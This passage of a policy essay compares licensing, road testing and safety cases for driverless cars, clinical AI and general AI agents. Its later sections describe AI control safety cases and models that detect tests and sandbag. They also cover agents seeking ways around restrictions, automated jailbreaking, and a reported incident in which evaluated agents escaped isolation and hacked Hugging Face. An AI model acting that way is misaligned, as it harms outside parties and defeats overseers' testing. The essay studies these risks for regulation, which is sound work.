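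Manufacturers must manage safety throughout the vehicle's life and carry out simulation, field and road tests during development. IGARR's *China* (2026), which described the standard in March, says the assessment includes the safety case and conformity tests. TechNode reports that the standard also covers remote assistance, which Britain will leave to operator licensing.

China's representative told the UN drafting group that the national rules follow the draft GTR but add more detailed provisions. Detailed provisions make it easier to check whether a manufacturer has complied, but they cannot include tests for hazards nobody has identified. The government had approved some vehicles before it wrote the mandatory standard. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) mentions conditional approvals for two Level 3 vehicles.

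### The US federal government

A driverless car in the United States needs no federal approval of how it drives. Federal standards must be objective and measurable so that manufacturers can determine for themselves whether their vehicles comply. Braking distance can be measured this way, but a safety case is harder to judge objectively because competent reviewers can disagree about whether it is convincing.

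The Alliance for Automotive Innovation suggests that the government could require written safety cases and audit them, without reviewing them before the cars are released. It says that NHTSA currently has neither the legal authority nor the technical capacity for advance review, and that no jurisdiction can yet assess safety cases in the depth that the GTR envisages. The group has an interest in saying so, but if it is right, countries that adopt type approval for driverless cars will have to approve or reject them without being able to assess their safety cases in that depth.

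The *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a House bill, would require manufacturers to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported. In written testimony on the draft, Brooks (2026) said companies could put vehicles into commercial service without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". Consumer Reports likewise warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without an independent check.

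Making a safety case available is very different in practice from having it approved. An agency that can ask for the document will tend to do so after something has gone wrong, when it is most useful for finding the cause but too late to prevent the first crash. Writing the document may still help, because engineers sometimes find gaps when they have to set out an argument. NHTSA has shown some interest in safety cases. In October 2026 it gave the UN drafting group a paper that included them among its potential chapters, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

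For now, federal oversight mostly begins after a vehicle is released. Companies must report certain crashes, and NHTSA can investigate defects and seek recalls. In 2026 NHTSA asked to renew the reporting requirement in a lighter form. Consumer Reports wanted NHTSA to collect more data, including miles driven, whether the car had left its operational design domain (ODD) and whether remote staff were involved.

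### California

States regulate the operation of driverless vehicles, and California's system comes closest to a staged license. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. Rules announced in April 2026 require 50,000 miles of testing in each testing stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* says companies must also prepare a safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, its software and how the company operates it.

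These distances are far too short to establish a crash rate. At the human rate that Waymo uses for San Francisco, people would average about 0.34 injury crashes in the 50,000 driverless miles. A fleet with three times that rate would average about one, and would have a 37% chance of having none. To show that fatal crashes are no more frequent than with human drivers, a company would need 6,000 times as many miles. The requirement will expose cars that make frequent mistakes, but the argument about rare mistakes has to rest almost entirely on the safety case.

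Manufacturers must also have their permit modified before making any of seven kinds of change. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) gives the level of automation and the days of operation as examples. Each modification adds requirements for mileage, documents and the safety case. This partly answers the objection that safe driving in easy conditions is weak evidence of safety in harder ones, because the company cannot rely only on its old record. The law firm warns companies to allow time for permit modifications when they plan changes.

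Police can now cite a company when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic rule, and local officials can restrict the cars' access to an area during an emergency (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). The citations could give the DMV a record, independent of the company, of bad driving that did not end in a crash.

### Cruise in San Francisco

In California, Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, needed permission from the DMV to operate driverless cars on public roads and from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers in them. On August 10, 2023, the Commission allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, the DMV asked the company to halve the number of cars it was operating.

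On the night of October 2, a Cruise car hit the pedestrian whom a human driver had thrown into its path. The car stopped, but its software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision (Fortune, 2024). It then began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met the DMV the next morning. Cruise later acknowledged that the DMV had accused it of not disclosing at that meeting that the car had moved forward again and dragged her. The DMV heard about the dragging from another government agency, and received the full video from Cruise on October 13. On October 24, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The Public Utilities Commission also suspended Cruise's permission, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024).

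The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that employees had tried to show regulators the full video but had technical problems, and had not described the dragging themselves. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, the firm explained that Cruise was preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed its car, instead of the human driver, for the accident. The firm said the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead.

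That finding was provisional because the firm was still reviewing documents and had been unable to interview some employees (Stanford CIS, 2024). In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Road testing was unlikely to reveal the fault, because a car would have had to hit someone who ended up underneath it, misclassify the collision and then decide to pull over. A fleet might drive millions of miles without encountering that sequence. Engineers could have staged it with a dummy on a track, but they would have had to think of it first.

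A safety case might have led Cruise to think of this hazard, but California did not require one at the time. Pulling over after a collision is safe only if nobody is trapped under the car or in its way, and a reviewer who asked what the rule assumed could have found this defeater without any driving. In a HAZOP analysis, reviewers would also have asked what happens if the car misidentifies the type of collision. This is easy to see in hindsight, and nobody can say whether Cruise's reviewers would have asked. But the hazard follows from a single written rule, so it was much easier to foresee than a pickup being towed backwards.

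The draft UN rules would require a vehicle to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent", which would have been much safer for this pedestrian. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that in parts of the United States such a person may take a long time to arrive, and a stopped car can itself be dangerous on a fast road. A rule for all roads would have to address that objection.

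The permits allowed the DMV to end Cruise's driverless service statewide with a single order, though they did not prevent the crash. They also gave the agencies leverage after the suspension. Cruise then commissioned the legal investigation and a separate technical one. It told the Public Utilities Commission that a judge there had ordered it to attach the investigators' report to its request for a settlement. The company later recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

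The permit system worked slowly, however, because the DMV depended on Cruise to explain what had happened. For three weeks after the crash, the company still had permission to operate other cars with the same fault. If the DMV had understood the full sequence at the first meeting, it could have acted within a day or two. A duty to hand over the recorded data automatically would have helped more than a few million more miles of testing. Britain's Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information, so employees have a strong reason to tell regulators what a video shows if the connection fails while it is playing.

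### Restricting Waymo in 2026

In November 2026 the DMV used its powers more narrowly against Waymo. It treated the incident in the Highway 101 construction closure as a leading indicator and barred the company's cars from freeways, but let them continue on city streets.

Waymo has recalled its whole fleet twice. A software recall mostly means sending new code to the cars. It commits the company to a repair but does not show that the repair works, so the two recalls do not establish whether the cars are ready to return.

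Better evidence could come fairly quickly. If the cars' 11 entries into closed lanes were spread over six weeks, they averaged about one every four days. By the same rule that gives 300 million miles for fatal crashes, 12 days of equally heavy freeway driving without an entry would show with 95% confidence that the new software was better than the old. Showing a tenfold improvement would take about four months.

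But Waymo cannot gather those miles in its California robotaxi service while the restriction lasts. It would have to use safety drivers, simulation or freeways in other states, and the DMV would have to decide how well those results apply to driverless cars at construction closures in California.

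## Does the comparison hold for clinical software and general AI agents?

Licensing, massive testing and assurance cases all suit driverless cars fairly well. The cars do one job, a crash is easy to recognize, and there are good records of how often human drivers crash. Software that treats patients has some of these advantages, and medicine already has a licensing system to copy. General AI agents, which carry out many kinds of computer tasks with little supervision, have almost none of these advantages.

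### Licensing software as a clinician

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical software as a device. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) reports that the agency has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools this way, mostly for narrow tasks. Newer chatbots can do a much wider range of clinical work. One company may build the underlying model, another adapt it and a third add plug-ins, which leaves nobody clearly accountable for the result.

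Bressman and colleagues would license such software much as states license physicians, ideally through a new federal board. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, from a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out the parallels:

| Physician | Software |
|---|---|
| Board examinations | Technical tests of each predefined competence |
| Supervised clinical training | Supervised pilot in accredited centers |
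| Scope of practice | Approved functions, patients and degree of autonomy |
| Hospital privileges | A hospital committee decides on local use and can switch the software off |
| Periodic reassessment | Updated tests every year, plus reports on clinical performance |
| Discipline | Probation, required patches, suspension or loss of the license |

This combines an examination license with a staged one. A second proposal, by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, describes the examination in more detail. As Bergman explains in Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, the software would have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. It would then treat a set number of patients while human clinicians reviewed its cases. A first license might let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe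 without a clinician.

The exam scores have the same weakness as a road test. A new doctor with a median score has also spent years around patients, and the score doesn't measure whether software would notice that a patient is confused. The supervised period is much better evidence. Bergman also wants each hospital to check the software on its own patients, because a vendor's good results may not carry over. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, as a cautionary example.

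### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah is already running something like a staged license, though it has not created a license for AI. In January 2026 it used a 2024 state law to waive some of its rules for 12 months so that software from a company called Doctronic could renew existing prescriptions. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets three phases. The last column of the table below applies the rule that gave 300 million miles for cars, and assumes that physicians find no dangerous renewal.

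| Phase | Patients | Physician review | What a clean record shows, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | Fewer than 1 patient in 83 would get a dangerous renewal |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Fewer than 1 in 417, counting both phases |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on the number sampled |

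The first two phases would expose common errors but could easily miss one that affects one patient in 1,000, and later sampling would be slow to find it. If physicians checked 5% of renewals, the software would have to process about 60,000 before they had a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error. By then, the software would have made about 60. Pharmacists and patients might notice some of these sooner, and either can ask for a physician.

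The main measure of safety is how often the physician agrees with the software. Doctronic's list of benchmarks includes this rate but gives no passing score. The rate can also mislead because of automation bias, which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as a human supervisor coming to trust a machine completely. A physician who sees the software's recommendation first may approve a renewal that he or she would otherwise have questioned. Agreement would be better evidence if physicians made their own decision before seeing the software's.

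The pilot's equivalent of an ODD is unusually clear. The software may renew only drugs on a fixed list, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and it may not change a dose or handle controlled substances. But the list includes apixaban, a blood thinner whose proper dose can depend on kidney function, and the drug stays on the list even if a patient's kidneys fail. The software asks about recent illnesses and laboratory tests, but patients may not know the answers or may misremember them. In May the state examined whether to require access to patients' health records, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared such access with the information clinicians normally have when they renew prescriptions.

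That comparison raises the same problem as choosing whether to compare autonomous cars with average or careful drivers. Doctronic told the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) described a stricter practice, in which a clinician must reassess the patient for every refill, and asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the software was live. The state refused, and in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce replied that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This answers the board for the first phase only, since the later phases remove that review.

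After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Physicians and the software had disagreed on some cases, none rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. In July the company expected to move soon to fully automated renewals, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In November it was still in the first phase, according to Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026), so no patient had yet depended on the software alone.

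In October, Utah approved software from another company, Nolla Health, that writes initial prescriptions for acne, again with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Writing a first prescription is harder than renewing one because no clinician has already chosen the drug.

### A licensed function or a licensed provider

Bressman supports licensing but called Utah's approach "a flawed regulatory playbook" in the subtitle of *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026). Other supporters of licensing want much faster approval. The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has written a model state bill that would let companies obtain a license to provide care through AI, including AI that prescribes without supervision. The institute argues in *The AI Clinical Services Act* that this would ease doctor shortages and bring unregulated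 software under medical rules.

Under the bill, new companies would start with a two-year provisional license. If the state did not decide within 90 days, the company would receive the license automatically, based on its own sworn statement, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). An understaffed agency could therefore license software without reading the evidence, which would defeat the purpose of a provisional stage. Versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.

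Nurses and physicians quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, published by the union AFT, say the bill would weaken protections for patients. The American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy in June that AI should assist physicians and not decide autonomously. Its October framework is more open to autonomy. According to Nonalgorithmic, the framework would authorize a system for "a defined clinical capacity" and explicitly says that this is not a license to practice medicine. This narrower authorization is easier to support with evidence, because examiners can test how a system renews blood pressure prescriptions but can hardly test everything a provider might do.

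Federal law has not settled whether AI may prescribe without a human's approval. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would allow it. The FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). States enacted 33 laws on AI in health care in the first seven months of 2026, so a company may face quite different rules from one state to the next.

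### Proposals for general AI

A general AI agent usually runs on a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text) that the agent's developer connects to tools such as a web browser. The same model might renew prescriptions for one customer and write software for another. Proposals for regulating the most capable, or "frontier", models also use licensing, massive testing and assurance cases.

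In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above some level of capability and be able to revoke the license. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body that September. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that licensing development would concentrate power in a few companies, and that governments should instead regulate how people use models. Altman later changed his position, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

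Evaluation before release has wider support, at least while it is voluntary. Government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models by agreement with the developers. In 2026 a White House executive order proposed voluntary federal review of models that affect national security. Bergman told Penn LDI that these reviews examine the model, but the danger to patients depends on where and how a clinic uses it.

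Safety cases for AI models are newer. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, helped write a template for one kind of case, published as *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024). Its top claim is that a model cannot give attackers dangerous help with hacking. The argument goes as follows:

1. Experts list the ways in which the model could cause serious harm.
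2. For each one, they choose test tasks that the model would have to be able to do.
3. Testers try hard to get the model to do them.
4. It fails, so it lacks the ability to cause that harm.

This is called an inability argument, and it stops working once the model succeeds. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards would hold even if the model tried to cause harm. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for an agent that works inside an AI company and might leak secret data. A team of testers plays a hostile model and tries to get data past the safeguards. The developer then has to argue that the testers brought out the model's full ability to leak data, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use, and that its predictions from the results were cautious.

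Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this second approach, in which the assurance case relies as little as possible on the model itself. They say that training can improve a model's behavior remarkably well, but that nobody can predict when the effect will fail. They want a separate, well-understood guard to enforce the rules, like a car's emergency brake.

| Means | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| License for the developer or model | Neither the US government nor the EU requires one |
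| Evaluation before release | Required by the EU for the most capable general-purpose models; federal review is voluntary in the United States |
| Safety case | The EU's voluntary code asks for something similar |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to comply. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable, what safety margins they allowed, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate the explanation. Those conditions are defeaters, so the report comes close to an assurance case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

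Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers, as The Next Web reported that month. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is lighter. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, but not to get the state's approval before releasing a model.

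### Without boundaries or a human rate

Engineers can list the hazards of software that renews prescriptions, but the list may be incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study of a system that monitors prescription drugs. The researchers used a hazard analysis method that includes the people and organizations around a machine, and they found hazards that nobody had recognized before. Listing the hazards of a general-purpose model is much harder because they depend on what each customer does with it.

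One answer is for the developer to support general claims about the model and for each customer to write a safety case for a particular use. A hospital might claim in its case that the agent can read a patient's record but cannot send a prescription. However, customers often train a model further for their own purposes, and Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this can unintentionally weaken its protections. A hospital that did so would have to repeat the developer's tests of those protections before relying on the results.

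An agent's permissions, such as which files it may open and how much money it may spend, can serve as its ODD. They are easier to specify than weather or traffic. But unlike a car that leaves its ODD because of fog, an agent may actively look for ways around restrictions that block its goal.

There is also no human accident rate to compare with. Nobody has counted how often office workers cause serious harm per million tasks, and "task" can mean anything from sending an email to running a company's accounts. Medicine has a similar problem. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that nobody knows whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for a sepsis tool.

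Without a human rate, an authority has to choose a limit directly. Bloomfield and Rushby give one failure in a million demands as an example of what "rarely" might mean. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 million representative tasks without a harmful failure. An agent that met this limit could still cause harm ten times a day if people gave it 10 million tasks a day. They therefore suggest that a general-purpose tool should perhaps meet a higher standard than any single application, even though assuring it seems harder.

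### Users who want it to fail

Some users of AI agents deliberately look for faults in the software, unlike a pedestrian who happens to confuse a self-driving car by wearing an unusual costume. If a safeguard against dangerous requests fails once in 1,000 varied attempts, an ordinary user may never see it fail, but somebody who automates 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of getting through. If the successful wording works every time and that person publishes it, the safeguard will fail close to 100% of the time for everyone who copies it.

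Attackers also change the operational profile after they see what the safeguards do. A developer's record from last month may therefore be weak evidence about next month, even if the software has not changed.

An outside team attacked the Doctronic system used in Utah's pilot and found potential vulnerabilities. The state's policy office answered that the guardrails make harm to typical users unlikely, which may be true but does not cover people who attack the system on purpose. Its stronger reply was that hard stops prevent unauthorized dispensing of controlled substances. If these stops work independently of the chatbot, they will hold whatever an attacker persuades the chatbot to say. A general agent has fewer such stops, because some customers will need almost anything that others must forbid.

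### A model that can recognize a test

A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one of each, the best model would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The result shows that models could recognize tests, but not that they behaved worse outside them. Models have become much more capable since then.

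More testing does not solve this. Under the formula for prior confidence, a faulty system becomes less likely to pass without a failure as testing continues. But if a model detects every test and misbehaves only when it detects none, it never fails during testing. Its probability of a clean result stays at 1 however long the test lasts, so a clean result is no evidence against this fault.

Testers can make their tasks more realistic, use recorded requests from real customers, or monitor the agent in service. The control safety case is partly protected here because human testers play the hostile model, so they don't depend on the model to reveal its own intentions. But the case still relies on the claim that testers brought out everything the model can do. If the model deliberately performed poorly on ability tests, they would underestimate the safeguards it needs.

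### When the test harms outsiders

Evaluation before release is supposed to find dangers before they reach the public. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and had no part in the decision to run the test. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been communicating although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack.

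The incident also counts against any inability argument for those agents, because they had shown the relevant ability. Developers test agents' hacking skills because they do not yet know how strong those skills are, so they cannot use the test's result to show in advance that the test will be safe. They need a separate safety case before the evaluation starts, and it has to assume that the agents may be more capable than expected. California's testing permits for driverless cars are a precedent for requiring approval before testing.

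EU law may not cover this stage, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers argue the exemption covers tests like OpenAI's (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). By then, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

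The Act's wording supports arguments on both sides. The exemption does not apply to "testing in real world conditions", and agents that have entered another company's computers are clearly no longer in a laboratory. But the Act defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which fits poorly with an escape that nobody intended. The exemption also ends once a model is on the market, so two otherwise identical incidents could be treated differently if only one involved a released model.

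If the lawyers are right, a developer could have to give the Commission a detailed report on a model it sells, yet have no duty under the Act to contain the same model safely a month before release. Other laws, such as those against computer intrusion, would still apply. Signatories to the voluntary code, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are also expected to assess serious risks during development.

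## What does each approach cost, who bears the risk, and how can it be gamed?

When a regulator asks for a safety case, a long road test or a license application, it also decides who pays and who faces danger in the meantime.

Published prices are rare. The London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes an official inquiry's finding that the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Consultants charged over £3 million for a second one, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

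A long road test would cost far more. At a guessed $1 a mile, the 300 million miles needed to show that a car matches human drivers on fatal crashes would cost $300 million. A license applicant pays to produce the evidence that the authority demands. Five cars driving eight hours a day at 25 miles per hour would cover the 50,000 driverless test miles California requires in 50 days, for $50,000 at the same guessed rate. California also requires a safety case, which probably costs more.

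| | Assurance case | Massive testing | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Skilled engineers' time, often for years | Vehicles, drivers and years on the road | Evidence for the authority, plus the authority's own staff |
| What the company discloses | Its design, known hazards and reasoning | Mileage and failures, but little about the design | Whatever the authority demands, often in confidence |
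| Who judges | Reviewers, often chosen by the company | Anyone who can check the arithmetic, once somebody has set a limit | A public authority |
| Who is exposed while evidence is gathered | Almost nobody | Other road users, unless the test is simulated | Few people during an examination; a limited part of the public under a staged license |
| After an update | Engineers recheck the affected claims | The count may restart | The company may need new permission |
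| Who answers for a failure | The company that made the argument | The company that ran the test | The company, and politically the authority too |

The last row describes who has to explain a failure, which may differ from who is legally liable. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its owner sleeps in a reclined seat. The manufacturer's advertising had invited owners to do this, but the police arrest the owner. They consider the law on such cases unsettled, and propose holding the computer to a human driver's standard of care, with the manufacturer responsible. A safety case or a test record would be useful evidence in court, but wouldn't be enough to determine whom to sue.

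### A safety case for an aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. The manufacturer had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009), later described the aircraft's safety case in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He said that nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped write the case, and few people there knew it existed. Officials signed it off "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". The case did not close off or properly mitigate 40% of the risks, including the one that killed the crew, and it did not deal with the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where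 fuel and hot pipes were close together.

The inquiry blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case were therefore documenting a conclusion that everyone had already reached. The service record was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because it included fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and by 2006 the aircraft was older and flying more heavily than for most of those 30 years.

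Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would start from what could go wrong. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and proportionate to the danger. The armed forces would write them instead of the manufacturer, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. According to Haddon-Cave's statement on the review (2009), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority.

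The evidence that these measures work is mostly testimony. At an earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, senior executives said they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions to safety cases were. Their testimony is encouraging but does not show that accidents became rarer. The same inquiry also criticized bureaucratic safety cases written by outside consultants. It began reporting in 2001, the year work started on the Nimrod's safety case, so publishing good advice was not enough.

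Writing safety cases in-house would change little for driverless cars, because their developers generally do so already. But developers could involve the remote staff, mechanics and firefighters who see the cars fail. Haddon-Cave also cites the safety engineer Tim Kelly's warning that companies often have someone who can write a safety case but nobody skilled at challenging it. The lack of a skilled critic is probably the more serious problem for a developer with a product to launch.

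### Software built for the test

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that recognized the official emissions test. The software detected the test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In 2017, the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

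More laboratory tests would not have exposed the problem, because the cars would have passed them all. Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, reported it in 2014 after finding that emissions in use were higher than the official results implied (DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*).

A developer could tailor a driverless car to a published test without intending to cheat. Its engineers might fix each failure until the car passes every scenario on the list. The car would then handle those scenarios better, but its score would overstate how well it handles similar ones that are not on the list.

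Making the test harder to predict is the obvious safeguard. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA said it would add screening for such software. The European Union required new models to pass a test on real roads from September 2017. But the International Council on Clean Transportation's *New Real-Driving Emissions regulation* warned that new diesel cars could still emit three or more times the limit of 80 milligrams per kilometer. It estimated that measures such as random spot checks and a wider range of driving conditions could reduce emissions to 96 milligrams per kilometer by 2022. The campaign group Transport & Environment (2018) found that many new models were still dirty when customers drove them.

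Later evidence is much more favorable. Researchers measured the exhaust of passing cars across Europe between 2013 and 2023, and TU Dresden (2025) concludes that switching to road tests finally brought diesel cars into line with the requirements. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre also reports substantially lower emissions from models approved under the road test. Manufacturers had other reasons to improve after the scandal, so the test may not explain all of the improvement. Still, this is the best evidence for any of the safeguards discussed here, because it comes from cars in ordinary use.

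Regulators can copy only part of this for driverless cars, because no roadside instrument can measure a fatal crash rate the way one can measure a passing car's exhaust. They could vary their track tests without notice, pick cars at random from the fleet, and compare the test results with bad driving that is common enough for outsiders to count, such as failures to stop for pedestrians.

### A regulator that relies on the manufacturer

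Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017. Good Morning America explains that the agency delegates some certification work to manufacturers' own employees, under a program Congress created. This lets the agency use expertise it would otherwise have to duplicate, but it also means that employees check aircraft their own company wants to sell.

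The crashes involved MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had added it because the MAX's engines changed how the aircraft handled when the air met the wing at a steep angle. Rushby explains on his SRI International page that Boeing originally designed MCAS to act only when both this angle and the measured g-force were high. Boeing later dropped the g-force condition, so a single faulty angle sensor could trigger the software in routine flight. As far as Rushby could tell, the software met its requirements and the requirements were at fault, so an audit of the code alone would have missed the problem.

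A Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and called the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing withheld the test result from the FAA, according to the congressional committee that investigated the crashes (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020)). The committee also found several instances in which Boeing employees doing the FAA's work did not alert the agency to possible problems, and that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging.

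The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, calls this "regulatory capture". Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. If so, a manufacturer can satisfy every rule and still sell a dangerous aircraft, and the license falsely reassures passengers.

Lawmakers responded with proposals to strengthen federal oversight of certification. Such reforms are hard to judge from accident records, because even a badly supervised aircraft type may fly for years without a crash. The committee cites a draft survey in which many FAA employees said their senior leaders cared more about helping industry achieve its goals. The agency could get earlier signs of whether a reform works by repeating that survey and publishing how often and why managers overrule its engineers. Agencies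 that oversee driverless cars need such checks at least as much, because few have enough experts of their own to question what a company tells them.

### What does waiting cost?

Safeguards take time, and delay can also lead to deaths. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, compared two policies for American roads. One allows driverless cars onto the market when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions they explored, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

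Their model estimates deaths for each year with and without driverless cars, then takes the difference. It does not predict how quickly people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve. As Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain, users supply those assumptions, along with others such as the growth of travel and the future safety of conventional cars. They ran 500 scenarios, two of which RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes in detail:

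| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Time to reach 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The difference is 520,000 lives over a delay of 20 years, or about 26,000 for each year of delay. Almost all of these lives would be saved decades after release, when the cars are much safer and most people use them. In the first years, if driverless cars made up 1% of miles and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 40 of the roughly 39,000 annual road deaths. The estimated loss from waiting is so large because, in the model, a late release also postpones those later decades.

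Kalra and Groves defend this assumption by arguing that self-driving cars improve through driving, so rapid improvement without widespread use seems implausible. Waymo's record supports only part of this argument. Its cars did need public roads, but with a fleet of a few thousand in a handful of cities, they reached 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That exceeds the 75% threshold, at least for injuries. A company can evidently get that far by expanding in stages, without first selling mediocre cars to millions of people.

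Nobody could apply the 10% threshold before release anyway. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, detecting a 10% improvement in the death rate would take about 50 billion miles, well over 100 times as far as Waymo's cars had driven by mid-2026. Kalra herself said that researchers still had to find out how to tell when cars reach a given level of safety. (Her husband was then president of Nuro, a company that develops autonomous vehicles. RAND says that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the research.)

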